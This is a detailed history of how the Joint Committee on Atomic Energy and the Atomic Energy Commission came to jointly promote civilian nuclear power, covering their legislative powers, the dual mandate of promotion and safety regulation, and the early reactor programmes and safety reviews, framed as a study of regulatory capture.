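# The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission: how a congressional overseer and its agency came to promote the same industry, and what this suggests for AI

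## What were the Joint Committee and the Atomic Energy Commission, and what is regulatory capture?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created both the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Joint Committee, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, had charge of all legislation in Congress on military and civilian atomic energy, and it oversaw the Commission. The Commission was a federal agency led by five civilian commissioners, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. It ran the country's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. From 1954 it also had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and make sure that those stations were safe. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

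The Joint Committee may well have been both very powerful and a promoter of nuclear power. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". In 2004 the Congressional Research Service, in *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, told members of Congress that scholars had described it as one of the most powerful committees in US history, perhaps the most powerful. The 9/11 Commission had just proposed it as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies.

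### The fight of 1945 and 1946

During the Second World War the US Army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, and Congress as a whole knew almost nothing about it. Officials hid the money in the budgets of several agencies, and four men, the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in each chamber, passed the requests. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study of the Joint Committee is the main source for the Congressional Research Service, thought this informal group, which had kept the secret, may have been the model for the committee Congress later set up.

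After Hiroshima, the government had to decide who would run the atomic program in peacetime. On 6 September 1945 Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a rudimentary bill that few people noticed. The same day Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, proposed a joint committee of both chambers to study atomic energy. The Senate agreed without debate. The House let the proposal die because President Truman's allies there wanted to keep the issue within the existing committees, which Democrats controlled.

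The War Department already had a draft, which its lawyers had worked on with the Interim Committee, a group that advised Truman on the bomb. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it on 3 October. The May-Johnson bill would have set up a commission with control over every source of atomic energy, headed by a full-time administrator and deputy. The drafters meant civilians to hold those two posts, but according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the President could appoint military officers to them in certain circumstances. Both sides proposed a civilian commission on paper and disagreed about how large a role to allow the military, so the usual description of the quarrel as "military against civilian control" slightly oversimplifies it.

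May allowed one day of public hearings. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, spoke for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the chief organisers of wartime science. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Many of the project's scientists objected. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon called the single day a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". The scientists came to Washington, founded a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won over groups as different as the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters. May conceded a second day of hearings.

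Scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites warned, in a petition that Szilard brought to the hearing, that the new officials would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", since their own security rules could hide whatever they did from their critics. The law that Congress finally passed dealt with this problem by giving eighteen legislators access to the secrets, while nearly everybody else was still denied it.

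Truman withdrew his support from the May-Johnson bill that autumn. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the bill's severe limits on his power to remove the administrator or the commissioners. The National WWII Museum gives more credit to the scientists and the public outcry. The two explanations are compatible, though the limits on the President's power would have worried the White House even if Szilard had not opposed the bill.

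Meanwhile McMahon had persuaded the Senate to create its own special committee, with him as chairman. Vandenberg argued for keeping it small, partly because a large committee scatters responsibility and partly because the executive branch would more readily trust a few members with secret information. After hearings that began in late November, McMahon introduced a new bill on 20 December 1945 that placed atomic energy under a full-time civilian commission. The version that his committee sent to the Senate the following spring also provided for oversight by a joint congressional committee.

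Senators added a Military Liaison Committee to the bill, which gave the armed services a formal voice. The scientists had wanted openness, but late changes introduced heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946. The House passed it on 20 July, after supporters of the May-Johnson approach had tried and failed to send it back to committee. Truman signed it on 1 August.

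The resulting law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created a government monopoly. It declared that the development of atomic energy should serve the public welfare, the standard of living, free competition and world peace, all subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". It made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant capable of making it in quantities that would matter for a bomb. Private firms could only run such plants under contract. The United States therefore had nuclear contractors in 1946 but no nuclear power industry, which complicates any account in which the industry took over its regulator.

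Congress spent little time debating the committee that would oversee this monopoly. The Congressional Research Service found that the Senate debate dwelt on patents and commercial uses, and the House debate on private enterprise and whether the Commission could keep secrets. Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican representative from Connecticut, said many members disliked the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" of the five commissioners but feared the country would be less safe without them. That unease probably explains why members accepted a strong overseer so readily. The committee's job from the start was both to help the Commission and to judge it. McMahon gave the fullest rationale in a written explanation of the bill, where he wrote that Congress needed a means of watching over the Commission "to assist it with new laws" and "to assess its operations".

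### Dates

On 1 January 1947, as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* records, the Army handed its atomic work to the Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* covers the 1954 law, and the official historians Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, the breakup of the agency. The main dates are these:

- 1 August 1946: Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates the Commission and the Joint Committee.
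- 30 August 1954: President Eisenhower signs a new Atomic Energy Act, which opens reactors to private firms.
- 11 October 1974: President Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act. It gives the Commission's safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration.
- 19 January 1975: the two new agencies begin work.
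- 5 August 1977: Congress abolishes the Joint Committee.
- 1 October 1977: the Energy Research and Development Administration becomes part of the new Department of Energy.

### How Congress normally makes laws and spends money

Knowing how hard it usually is to pass a bill helps explain the Joint Committee's power. The Senate and the House of Representatives must pass the same text before it can go to the President, and each chamber does the detailed work in its own standing committees, which have fixed subjects. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that covers its subject. That committee can hold hearings, rewrite the bill and vote to report it to the full chamber. It can also do nothing, and most bills end there. If the first chamber passes the bill, a committee in the second chamber, with different members and a different chairman, repeats the process.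 When the two versions differ, the chambers can appoint a conference committee to agree on one text, which both chambers must then approve.

An agency or a company that wants something from Congress therefore has to satisfy two independent groups of legislators. For example, the House Military Affairs Committee reported the May-Johnson bill favourably in November 1945. But senators quarrelled over which committee should have it, and McMahon's special committee wrote a competing bill.

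Joint committees, which draw members from both chambers, normally study a subject and publish their findings but cannot report bills to the floor. The Joint Economic Committee, for example, which Congress also created in 1946, was meant to supply independent facts and analysis on the economy. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could report bills, so a bill on atomic energy went through one committee instead of the usual two.

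Congress permits a programme and funds it through separate laws. An authorisation permits the programme to exist and often sets a ceiling on its cost. An appropriation lets the agency draw the money from the Treasury. Suppose an agency wants to build a test reactor for $50 million. The committees that deal with the agency's subject must first get a law through Congress that authorises the reactor. The appropriations committees, which have different members and must consider the whole federal budget, then decide how much of the $50 million to provide this year. They may provide half of it or none, even though the reactor has been authorised.

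An agency's authorisation can be permanent, or it can lapse and need renewal. If it is permanent, only the appropriations committees have regular yearly power over the agency. If it must be renewed every year, the subject committee has that power too, because the agency needs its permission as well as money. The Commission began with a permanent authorisation in 1946 and lost it piece by piece after 1954, which gave the Joint Committee more power over it.

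### Capture, iron triangles and dual mandates

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The idea is old, but the economist George Stigler gave it its best-known form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually seek and obtain regulation, and that it mostly works for their benefit. Many people had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and that bad regulation is a mistake.

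He treats regulation as something that is bought and sold. The state can pay a firm a subsidy, keep new competitors out of its market, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix its prices. The politicians who control these powers need votes and money, which a small number of firms with a great deal at stake can organise to provide. Millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars have little reason even to find out what happened. On this account, the regulator can drift towards the industry without anyone being corrupt.

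Stigler's theory makes capture close to the normal condition of regulation, which makes it less useful for telling captured agencies from others. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a narrower definition, in which capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This excludes a single bad decision, and it excludes an agency that favours an industry out of its own conviction, however much the industry gains.

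Political scientists use the terms "iron triangle" and "subgovernment" for a stable alliance of an agency, a congressional committee and an industry that settles policy with little outside interference. The committee gives the agency its laws and helps it get money, the agency gives the industry contracts, licences or favourable rules, and the industry gives the committee's members campaign support and jobs in their districts. The term "capture" implies that the influence came from the industry. In an iron triangle, all three may simply want the same thing, and any one of them may have started the alliance.

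A dual mandate is a legal duty on one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. The 1954 Act gave both duties to the Commission, which also continued to make weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its account of the period, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Stricter safety rules cost builders money and time, so officials who impose them set back their own agency's goal of promoting the industry. A dual mandate does not prove that the industry influences the agency, however. An agency could carry out both duties honestly, and an agency responsible only for safety could still come under an industry's influence.

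### The puzzle of the overseer

People who suspect that an industry has captured an agency usually turn to the legislature. Legislators can summon the agency's officials, cut its budget, rewrite its statute and, in the Senate, reject its nominees. They also answer to voters, including the people a lax regulator puts at risk. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress can oversee agencies without monitoring them constantly, by responding to "fire alarms", the complaints of citizens and interest groups who notice a problem.

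All of this assumes that the overseers and the agency want different things. If they share the same interest, hearings become friendly and complaints go to people inclined to dismiss them. Paired capture here means that an agency and the legislators who oversee it serve the same interest, so neither checks the other. It is worse than the capture of an agency alone because it disables the usual means of correction while oversight appears, from outside, to continue.

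The Joint Committee watched the Atomic Energy Commission closely, so neglect does not explain why its oversight failed. It had a statutory right to know what the Commission was doing, and it used that right with a vigour that the Congressional Research Service thinks arguably has no equivalent today. It had about twenty staff when most standing committees could have ten. Green and Rosenthal found its essence in a "positive sense of mission", and the mission was to develop atomic energy. Its members mostly wanted to know why the Commission was not moving faster. From late 1949 they generally pressed a willing but cautious Commission to expand its programmes, and in 1955 they set out to speed up civilian nuclear power.

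## What powers did the Joint Committee have that other committees lacked?

The Joint Committee's original charter was a five-paragraph section of the 1946 Act. Its most important paragraph directed the committee to make "continuing studies" of the Commission and of atomic energy, and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". It also required every bill mainly about the Commission or atomic energy to go to the committee, and directed the committee's senators and representatives to report their recommendations to their own chambers.

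Congress left many of the committee's procedures unspecified. Green and Rosenthal found no sign that it had considered which chamber the chairman would come from, how a mixed committee would handle nominations that only the Senate confirms, or how bills would get from the committee to the two floors. Their work is still the fullest account of the committee's powers. It appeared first as a George Washington University study, Green's *The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1961), and then as a book, Green and Rosenthal's *Government of the atom* (1963). The 1961 study's evidence ends in 1960, so it misses the committee's widest formal authority, which came in 1963.

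Green and Rosenthal argued that the committee's power grew through practice. They called its role from 1947 to 1949 relatively passive, and the record of legislation supports this description. In a pamphlet about its own work, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) listed every atomic energy law since 1946. Only four date from 1947 to 1950, and they concern the commissioners' terms of office, their pay, the Military Liaison Committee and the legal status of land at Los Alamos. After 1954 the committee recommended several amendments to the Atomic Energy Act every year.

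Practice only partly explains the committee's power, because Congress also expanded its legal powers in 1951, 1954, 1957 and 1963. But bills to expand those powers were about atomic energy, so they went to the committee itself.

### One committee for both chambers

For most of its existence, the Joint Committee kept every other committee except Appropriations out of atomic energy matters. The Congressional Research Service describes it as almost a one-chamber legislature inside a two-chamber Congress, and its procedures fit that description well.

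The chairman and the ranking member normally introduced the administration's proposal at the same time. The committee held one set of hearings, rewrote the proposal and sent a new bill to each chamber with the same written report, on the same day or within a few days. The committee's nine senators then defended the bill in the Senate, and its nine representatives did so in the House. The chamber that voted second usually adopted the other's version, or the two settled their differences by briefly exchanging amendments.

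If that failed, the chambers appointed a conference committee with members drawn from the Joint Committee, so the people who had written the bill also negotiated the compromise over it. Only four of the annual bills authorising the Commission's programmes from 1958 to 1977 needed a conference, those for the fiscal years 1958, 1959, 1962 and 1963.

The Joint Committee's eighteen members voted as one body. A conference committee needs a majority of the members from each chamber, but the Joint Committee needed only ten votes in total. Nine representatives and one senator could have sent the Senate a bill that the committee's other eight senators opposed. In practice, the members looked for agreement. Craig Hosmer, a Republican representative from California on the committee, told the House in 1960 that they tried to write reports acceptable to everyone and published separate views only after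 "a somewhat fundamental divergence of philosophical opinion".

When the committee was mostly united, Congress almost always followed it, even against strong opposition from the administration. Green and Rosenthal attributed this partly to ignorance. Few other members knew much about atomic energy or cared about it, and those who did had less information than they would have had on another subject. Congress also had only one measure to consider, when the House and the Senate would normally have had two or more competing ones.

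The committee's design may not be the only reason it worked smoothly. The same party controlled both chambers throughout the committee's thirty years, so nobody knows how it would have worked in a divided Congress.

### The Price-Anderson Act, step by step

*Public Law 85-256* (1957) limited the nuclear industry's liability for reactor accidents and provided for the government to cover part of the damage. Congress said the law was meant to protect the public and encourage "the development of the atomic energy industry".

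If the bill had concerned chemical plants, the House might first have argued over whether the committee for commerce or the one for legal claims should handle it, and critics who lost in the House could have tried again before a Senate committee.

The atomic bill needed the approval of only one committee, but that did not guarantee it would pass, at least at the first attempt. The Joint Committee heard witnesses on government indemnity on six days in May and June 1956 and approved a bill that year. Chet Holifield, a Democratic representative from California, dissented because he thought the bill was an uneconomic subsidy. Congress did not enact it.

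The bill came back in 1957 as H.R. 7383. Its sponsors, Representative Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, both sat on the Joint Committee, and Anderson was its vice chairman. The House passed the bill on 1 July and the Senate on 16 August, with little controversy or discussion, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. It became law on 2 September.

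The committee was therefore the only place where a critic could stop the bill before it reached the floor. Holifield, a member, had raised his doubts there in 1956. A legislator outside the committee who shared them would have had to raise them on the floor, against committee members who had studied the subject for years and could see documents that he could not.

The committee could write its own bills. In 1958 it drafted an amendment to let the United States share more military atomic information with allies. Its report on the bill, which is included in *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958), recommended that the Senate pass it unchanged. The bill became law on 2 July.

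### Access to secrets

Any committee can ask an agency for information, but the Commission was legally required to give the Joint Committee information without being asked, while decisions were still open. Herbert Jasper, who studied the committee for the Congressional Research Service in 1975, thought it mattered that this duty was in a statute, because the Commission might have ignored the same words in an ordinary resolution of Congress.

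By the 1970s the Commission was sending the committee a classified progress report twice a year, along with many reports on individual projects, and the two staffs were in touch every day. Committee members and staff also visited laboratories and checked items for themselves. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee exerted its influence largely by taking part in executive deliberations as they happened, and secondarily by legislating.

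*Public Law 703* (1954), the new Atomic Energy Act, extended the duty to the Defense Department, which now had to keep the committee fully and currently informed about its own atomic work. Every other agency had to answer the committee's questions on the subject. The State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, among others, briefed the committee.

Other committees had no comparable access to information about atomic weapons. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri was a senior member of both the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees, but the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the United States kept its atomic weapons overseas. He learned where they were after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. In eighteen years on Armed Services, he had not learned how many atomic weapons the country had or how the Pentagon bought them.

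The 1954 Act also let the committee classify information that originated within it, such as its own reports. The committee could authorize its members, employees and consultants to carry firearms on duty. It kept its files in vaults and had soundproofed offices with an armed guard.

The committee's monopoly on atomic information meant that it knew things its colleagues in Congress did not, but it needed the Commission's agreement before it could tell them. Under the 1954 Act the Commission decided which atomic data to declassify, jointly with the Defense Department where weapons were concerned, and the committee could not overrule them. By the committee's own account, its members kept to the Commission's classifications and often had its experts check their speeches. Kennedy Maize, a journalist hostile to the arrangement, therefore went too far when he wrote in Power Magazine's *Too Dumb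 to Meter, Part 3* that the committee could reveal or conceal secret testimony at will.

That put the rest of Congress in a poor position to judge either body. In 1974 Congress passed a bill, S. 3802, "to provide available nuclear information to committees and Members of Congress". Papers in the Ford Library show that the bill required the Joint Committee's members to report formally to their own chambers every year. The 1946 Act had already required them to report "from time to time". The Commission did not object to the bill.

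### Staff, members and chairmen

Most standing committees could have only ten staff, four professional and six clerical, but the Joint Committee could hire whomever it thought necessary. Its twenty or so employees all worked for the full committee, in three loose groups that handled military, civilian and legal matters. The committee became free to set their salaries in 1954, when Congress dropped the 1946 Act's requirement that they follow the civil service scale. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly credits the 1946 Act with this freedom.

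The committee had only twenty people to follow a national weapons complex, so it borrowed from the rest of the government. It could use the "services, information, facilities, and personnel" of any department, including the Commission. Green and Rosenthal thought this power made the committee a hybrid of legislature and administration and left executive privilege, the doctrine by which presidents keep internal advice from Congress, "almost meaningless". Lewis Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman in 1953, did withhold information by claiming executive privilege, and suffered for it. Borrowing also had a drawback for an overseer, since much of the committee's information, and some of its help, came from the agency it oversaw.

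The membership rules favoured long service. No more than five of the nine members from each chamber could belong to one party, so no party could hold more than ten of the eighteen seats. Leaders of both chambers tended to appoint senior members. By custom they always included some from Armed Services and Foreign Relations (or its House equivalent) and balanced the regions represented. A seat did not count against a member's other assignments and had no time limit. Green and Rosenthal called this a "buyer's market". Holifield and Price, both appointed on 2 August 1946, were still on the committee in August 1974.

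The 1946 Act left the chairmanship open to members of either chamber, and senators held it for the first six years. McMahon was chairman first, then Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican from Iowa, and then McMahon again until his death in July 1952. Carl Durham, a representative from North Carolina, then served as acting chairman. In 1953 Sterling Cole of New York became the first House member to hold the post in his own right. The 1954 Act made the chairmanship alternate between the chambers with each new Congress, and the committee members from the chamber whose turn it was chose the chairman.

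Only the Joint Committee's Senate members handled nominations to the Commission and held the hearings, a power that a Senate committee would have had anyway. They used it to extract promises. In 1958, John McCone had to assure them that he shared their view of how to run the Commission before they would confirm him as its chairman.

### The legislative veto

Congress normally controls an agency by passing laws, which the President can veto. Under a legislative veto, the executive proposes an action, and Congress, or one chamber, can block it with a resolution that never goes to the President.

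The Joint Committee's version began in October 1951. Before the Commission exchanged secret atomic data with another country, it had to put the proposal before the committee and wait for thirty days in which Congress was in session. Later laws added more kinds of decision. By 1974 the list included these:

| Proposed action | Days of waiting |
|---|---|
| Agreement with another country on civilian atomic energy | 30 |
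| Adding to the legal list of special nuclear materials (plutonium, enriched uranium and the like) | 30 |
| Long-term electricity contract for the Commission's plants | 30 |
| Guaranteed price for plutonium made in licensed reactors | 45 |
| Terms for enriching uranium for private or foreign customers | 45 |
| Demonstration reactor arrangement that no authorisation act had approved | 45 |
| Agreement with an ally on military uses | 60 |

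The waiting period ran only while Congress was in session, and it paused during breaks of more than three days. An agreement that reached the committee just after Congress adjourned for the autumn could therefore wait for months.

Most of these powers fell short of a veto. The 1958 amendment expressly let Congress reject military agreements by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the President does not sign. The law gave Congress no such express power over the other items in the table, for which the committee gained time and advance notice. If it disliked a contract, it could hold hearings, threaten trouble over the next authorisation bill, or try to pass a law. Maize wrote that the committee could "nullify" executive actions, but legally it mostly could not.

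The committee seldom needed to block an action. Green and Rosenthal thought the obvious purpose of the waiting periods was to give it a chance to do so, and in many cases the threat was enough. Other committees had waiting-period provisions too, but none covered as much of one agency's business.

In many of these cases, the committee could also cut the waiting period short by its own resolution, without a vote in either chamber. In November 1954 it held nine days of hearings on a contract for the Commission to buy electricity from the Mississippi Valley Generating Company, and on 13 November it waived the waiting period. The Commission therefore had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the committee's eighteen members when it wanted to act quickly.

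The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes by resolution unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, six years after the committee was abolished. The decision would have invalidated the rule on military agreements. A requirement that an agency report a planned action and wait before taking it is easier to defend, because Congress must still pass a law to stop the action. A modern committee could probably have most of the powers in the table above.

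### Annual authorisation

Congress took away the Commission's permanent authorisation in three steps. In the 1954 Act it kept the standing permission for most spending but ended it for land, new plants and the expansion of old ones. Congress passed the first law authorising construction under this rule in July 1955. A 1957 amendment widened the range of spending that needed authorisation. In 1963 Congress extended the requirement to all of the Commission's activities, including its operating costs, through that year's authorisation act, which the Joint Committee had written.

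Authorization bills gave the committee a regular occasion to bargain with the Commission. Before 1954 it could question the Commission about a laboratory or a reactor and then write to complain. By the mid-1960s the Commission could not run the laboratory for another year until the committee had examined the request and sent a bill to both chambers. From 1957 the committee also used these bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed, and Green and Rosenthal observed that it refused to treat the President's budget ceilings as binding. Other members of Congress rarely amended the bills on the floor.

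### The limit: House Appropriations

Authorising a programme does not fund it, and the Joint Committee never controlled the appropriations committees. It came close in the Senate, where a 1951 rule let up to three of its senators sit with the Appropriations Committee when that committee considered atomic energy spending. This put senators who had shaped the programme in the meetings where others decided its budget. Maize overstated the effect of three extra seats in describing this as the Senate "essentially" ceding the power of the purse.

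The House never agreed to the same arrangement, although the Joint Committee's House members asked for it repeatedly. Observers said that the House Appropriations Committee regarded the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer", and Green and Rosenthal called relations between the two committees "stormy". House Appropriations was the main body in Congress outside the Joint Committee that reviewed the Commission's plans every year and could cut them, and it did not need the Joint Committee's approval to do so.

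In the early years the Joint Committee generally took the Commission's side in these fights. In one, the day before Congress was due to adjourn, it had to keep the Senate in session until dawn to get a compromise the Commission could accept.

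## How did one agency come to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety?

Until 1954 the Commission had almost no private nuclear industry to regulate, because the government owned the reactors. By 1953 several utilities, the Joint Committee, the Eisenhower administration and the Commission wanted companies to build nuclear power stations. The United States had plenty of coal and oil and did not expect to need nuclear electricity for about a generation. The urgency came mainly from the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or even Britain would take the lead, and Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee said the country would "not take second place in the contest".

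The Commission sent the Joint Committee two draft bills in February 1954. The committee's chairman, Sterling Cole, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the President too much authority, and the committee wrote its own. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the committee's counsel, George Norris, took the licensing sections almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which covered radio licences. As a result, reactors needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. Mazuzan and Walker were staff historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which they say did not restrict their access to documents or their conclusions.

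### The text of the 1954 Act

The Act required the Commission to run "a program to encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy. The Commission could do research that helped private firms, supply them with government-owned reactor fuel, give them access to secret technical data and license their plants. But it had to encourage participation only as far as was consistent with national defence and "with the health and safety of the public".

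To get a licence, a company had to be equipped to observe whatever safety standards the Commission set, and had to supply enough technical information for the Commission to find that the plant would give the public "adequate protection". The Act itself contained no safety standards, such as a limit on radiation, a minimum distance between a reactor and a town, or rules for design. Congress deliberately used broad language and left the details to the Commission's experts.

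Members had hardly discussed the dangers. The House and Senate reports on the bill called it "evident" that wider participation in atomic power need not endanger the public, although no commercial nuclear power station had yet operated in the United States.

The Act was more specific about limiting regulation. Before issuing an ordinary commercial licence, the Commission had to find that a type of reactor had "practical value", which it and the Joint Committee took to mean that the reactor could compete on cost with other sources of power. No reactor could, so the early power stations received licences under section 104, which covered medical, research and demonstration reactors and required the Commission to impose only the minimum regulation consistent with public health and safety. The law therefore called for the least regulation of the designs that engineers understood least. The Commission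 could still have decided that protecting public health and safety required strict regulation.

In 1954, some members of the Joint Committee considered creating separate agencies to develop and regulate atomic power. They decided against it because the country had few nuclear engineers, and two agencies would have competed for them and might have worked against each other. Mazuzan and Walker think the conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback at the time. Many at the Commission worried more about too much regulation than too little. Commissioner Willard Libby warned his colleagues in early 1955 that atomic power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

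### Helping companies build reactors

Utilities were interested in nuclear power but reluctant to pay for it. The first large civilian station, a 60-megawatt plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, went ahead in 1953 because the Commission financed and owned the reactor. The Duquesne Light Company provided the site and the turbines and bought the steam. The Commission hoped later stations would need less government money, and in January 1955 it announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program.

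A company that joined the programme on its original terms paid to build and run its own station. In return, the Commission offered three kinds of help:

- It lent the company uranium and waived the usual charge for the loan for seven years. The company still paid for the fuel it burned.
- Its national laboratories did agreed research for the project free of charge.
- It paid for some of the company's own research and development under a contract for a fixed sum, so the company bore any overrun. The Commission could then share the results with the rest of the industry.

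The Commission invited proposals four times:

| Invitation | Aimed at | Owner of the reactor | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1955 | Large prototypes | The utility | Yankee (Massachusetts), Hallam (Nebraska), a breeder reactor near Detroit |
| September 1955 | Plants of 5 to 40 megawatts for small utilities | The Commission | Elk River (Minnesota), Piqua (Ohio) |
| January 1957 | Advanced designs | The utility | Parr (South Carolina), Big Rock Point (Michigan), Pathfinder (South Dakota), Peach Bottom (Pennsylvania) |
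| August 1962 | Proven designs of at least 400 megawatts | The utility | Malibu and San Onofre (California), Connecticut Yankee |

The Commission offered more generous terms when utilities held back. Small and publicly owned utilities complained that they could not afford the 1955 terms, so in the second round the Commission offered to finance and own the reactors. This also got around the 1954 Act's ban on direct subsidies for building reactors. The Nebraska utility behind Hallam could not carry the financial risk either, and the Commission came to own that reactor too. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, call this the "Shippingport dilemma", in which the more the Commission helped, the more each project became a government reactor with a private partner.

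A five-person board from the Division of Reactor Development chose the first projects. It judged each proposal on its likely contribution to competitive nuclear power, its cost to the Commission, the financial risk the company would take, the company's competence, and the company's assurances that it would not abandon the project. Safety was not one of the criteria. The Commission examined safety later, when the company applied for a permit, after it had already chosen the project and promised to support it.

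When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, one government-owned and two private power reactors were running, and another twelve were planned or under construction. In February 1962, Holifield, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, told President Kennedy that the country had invested almost a billion dollars in atomic power. He was arguing for more money, and said only a "relatively short way" remained before nuclear power could compete.

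The industry also benefited from arrangements outside the programme. The government owned the very expensive plants that enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes this as an indirect subsidy. Until August 1964 the government also owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium, which private companies could only borrow. Congress then allowed private ownership and required all the material on loan to pass into private hands by 30 June 1973.

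The leading reactor manufacturers had learned the business as government contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and in exchange the government gave it a nuclear laboratory near its headquarters. Westinghouse ran another of the Commission's laboratories, where it developed the submarine reactor that led to Shippingport. By 1968 the two companies had won 77 per cent of American reactor orders. The Commission was therefore regulating companies it had trained and that had worked for it for twenty years.

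### A small regulatory staff

The Commission employed about 6,700 people in 1952, and its contractors employed about 135,000. At the end of 1955 the division that handled civilian licences, the Division of Civilian Application, had 143 employees. Fifty-eight of them worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mostly on licences for isotopes. When the group that reviewed reactor hazards joined the division that year, it had one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year the group had fourteen professionals. In 1960 the two branches that reviewed reactor designs had fifteen engineers and physicists between them.

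Mazuzan and Walker considered this staff small but adequate for the number of applications in 1960. The reviewers could also call on specialists elsewhere in the Commission, so the figures understate the expertise available. But many of those specialists worked in the divisions that developed reactors.

The Division of Civilian Application both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its head, the lawyer Harold Price, had one deputy for reactor hazards and another who worked mainly on promotion. Price reported to the general manager, who was also responsible for the weapons plants and for reactor development.

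Price's staff began writing the safety rules in December 1954. In March 1955, before the commissioners made a final decision on the rules, the staff met representatives of the utilities, the reactor vendors, the chemical industry and research organisations. The rules allowed the Commission to issue a conditional construction permit before an applicant had supplied all the technical information, if there was "reasonable assurance" that the applicant could build the plant without undue risk to the public. Kenneth Fields, the general manager, expected to issue these permits for all the demonstration power reactors.

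The Commission had a sensible reason for issuing conditional permits. It could not write detailed standards for designs that engineers were still inventing, and building prototypes was a way to find out how they behaved. But a conditional permit postponed the hardest safety questions until the company had spent most of its money. By then, refusing an operating licence would have been very costly for the company and awkward for the Commission, which had subsidised it.

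The commissioners generally preferred simple rules. The first draft of the rule on guarding reactor fuel required companies to keep double-entry accounts and take physical inventories. The commissioners found it too detailed, and Price's staff removed those requirements. Price argued that the fuel was "more valuable than gold", so companies would protect it out of self-interest. Strauss, the Commission's chairman, worried that enemy agents could secretly collect enough fuel for a weapon, and he doubted that the threat of prosecution under American law would stop them. The commissioners still approved the shorter rule.

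The Joint Committee was sometimes stricter than the Commission. In 1954 Strauss told the Committee that licensing individual reactor operators would burden the Commission, which should instead license the plant and hold the managers responsible. Representative Carl Hinshaw and Senator John Bricker disagreed, and Bricker pointed out that a whole community had an interest in whether an operator pulled the wrong lever. The Act included the requirement to license operators.

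### The Reactor Safeguards Committee

The Commission had created its first panel of outside safety experts in June 1947, with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman. Teller recalled that some of his friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In July 1953 the Commission merged it with a panel on reactor sites to form the Reactor Safeguards Committee.

Engineers usually improve machines by learning from accidents, but a reactor accident might endanger a whole city. Teller's panel therefore asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible one, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate. From 1951 the Commission required a written hazards report on each planned reactor, describing the site, the surrounding population, the possible accidents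 and the damage they might do.

The experts only gave advice, and the commissioners kept the decision about how to weigh safety against the rest of the atomic programme. The experts were also part-time, and their work grew quickly after the new Act. They held twenty meetings in the six years to 1953, then seven full meetings between the spring of 1954 and April 1955.

The committee was not always independent of the staff. From late summer 1956 until mid-1957 its chairman, Rogers McCullough, was also Price's deputy for hazard evaluation, on leave from the chemical company Monsanto. He supervised the reviewers while chairing the outside body that was supposed to give a second opinion, which worried some of its members.

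In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act also gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a basis in law, and required it to review every application for a power reactor and make its report public. The reports were short letters on which ten to fifteen experts could agree. Mazuzan and Walker found them rather bland, but most outsiders treated the committee as the final authority on whether a reactor was safe.

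### The studies of 1957 and 1961

The question of separating the two functions came up again in 1956, after a dispute over the Commission's permit for the breeder reactor near Detroit. Senator Clinton Anderson, then chairman of the Joint Committee, ordered its staff to investigate. David Toll, a staff lawyer, looked into whether the Commission should hold a public hearing on every reactor, publish its safety reports, and separate regulation from its other work.

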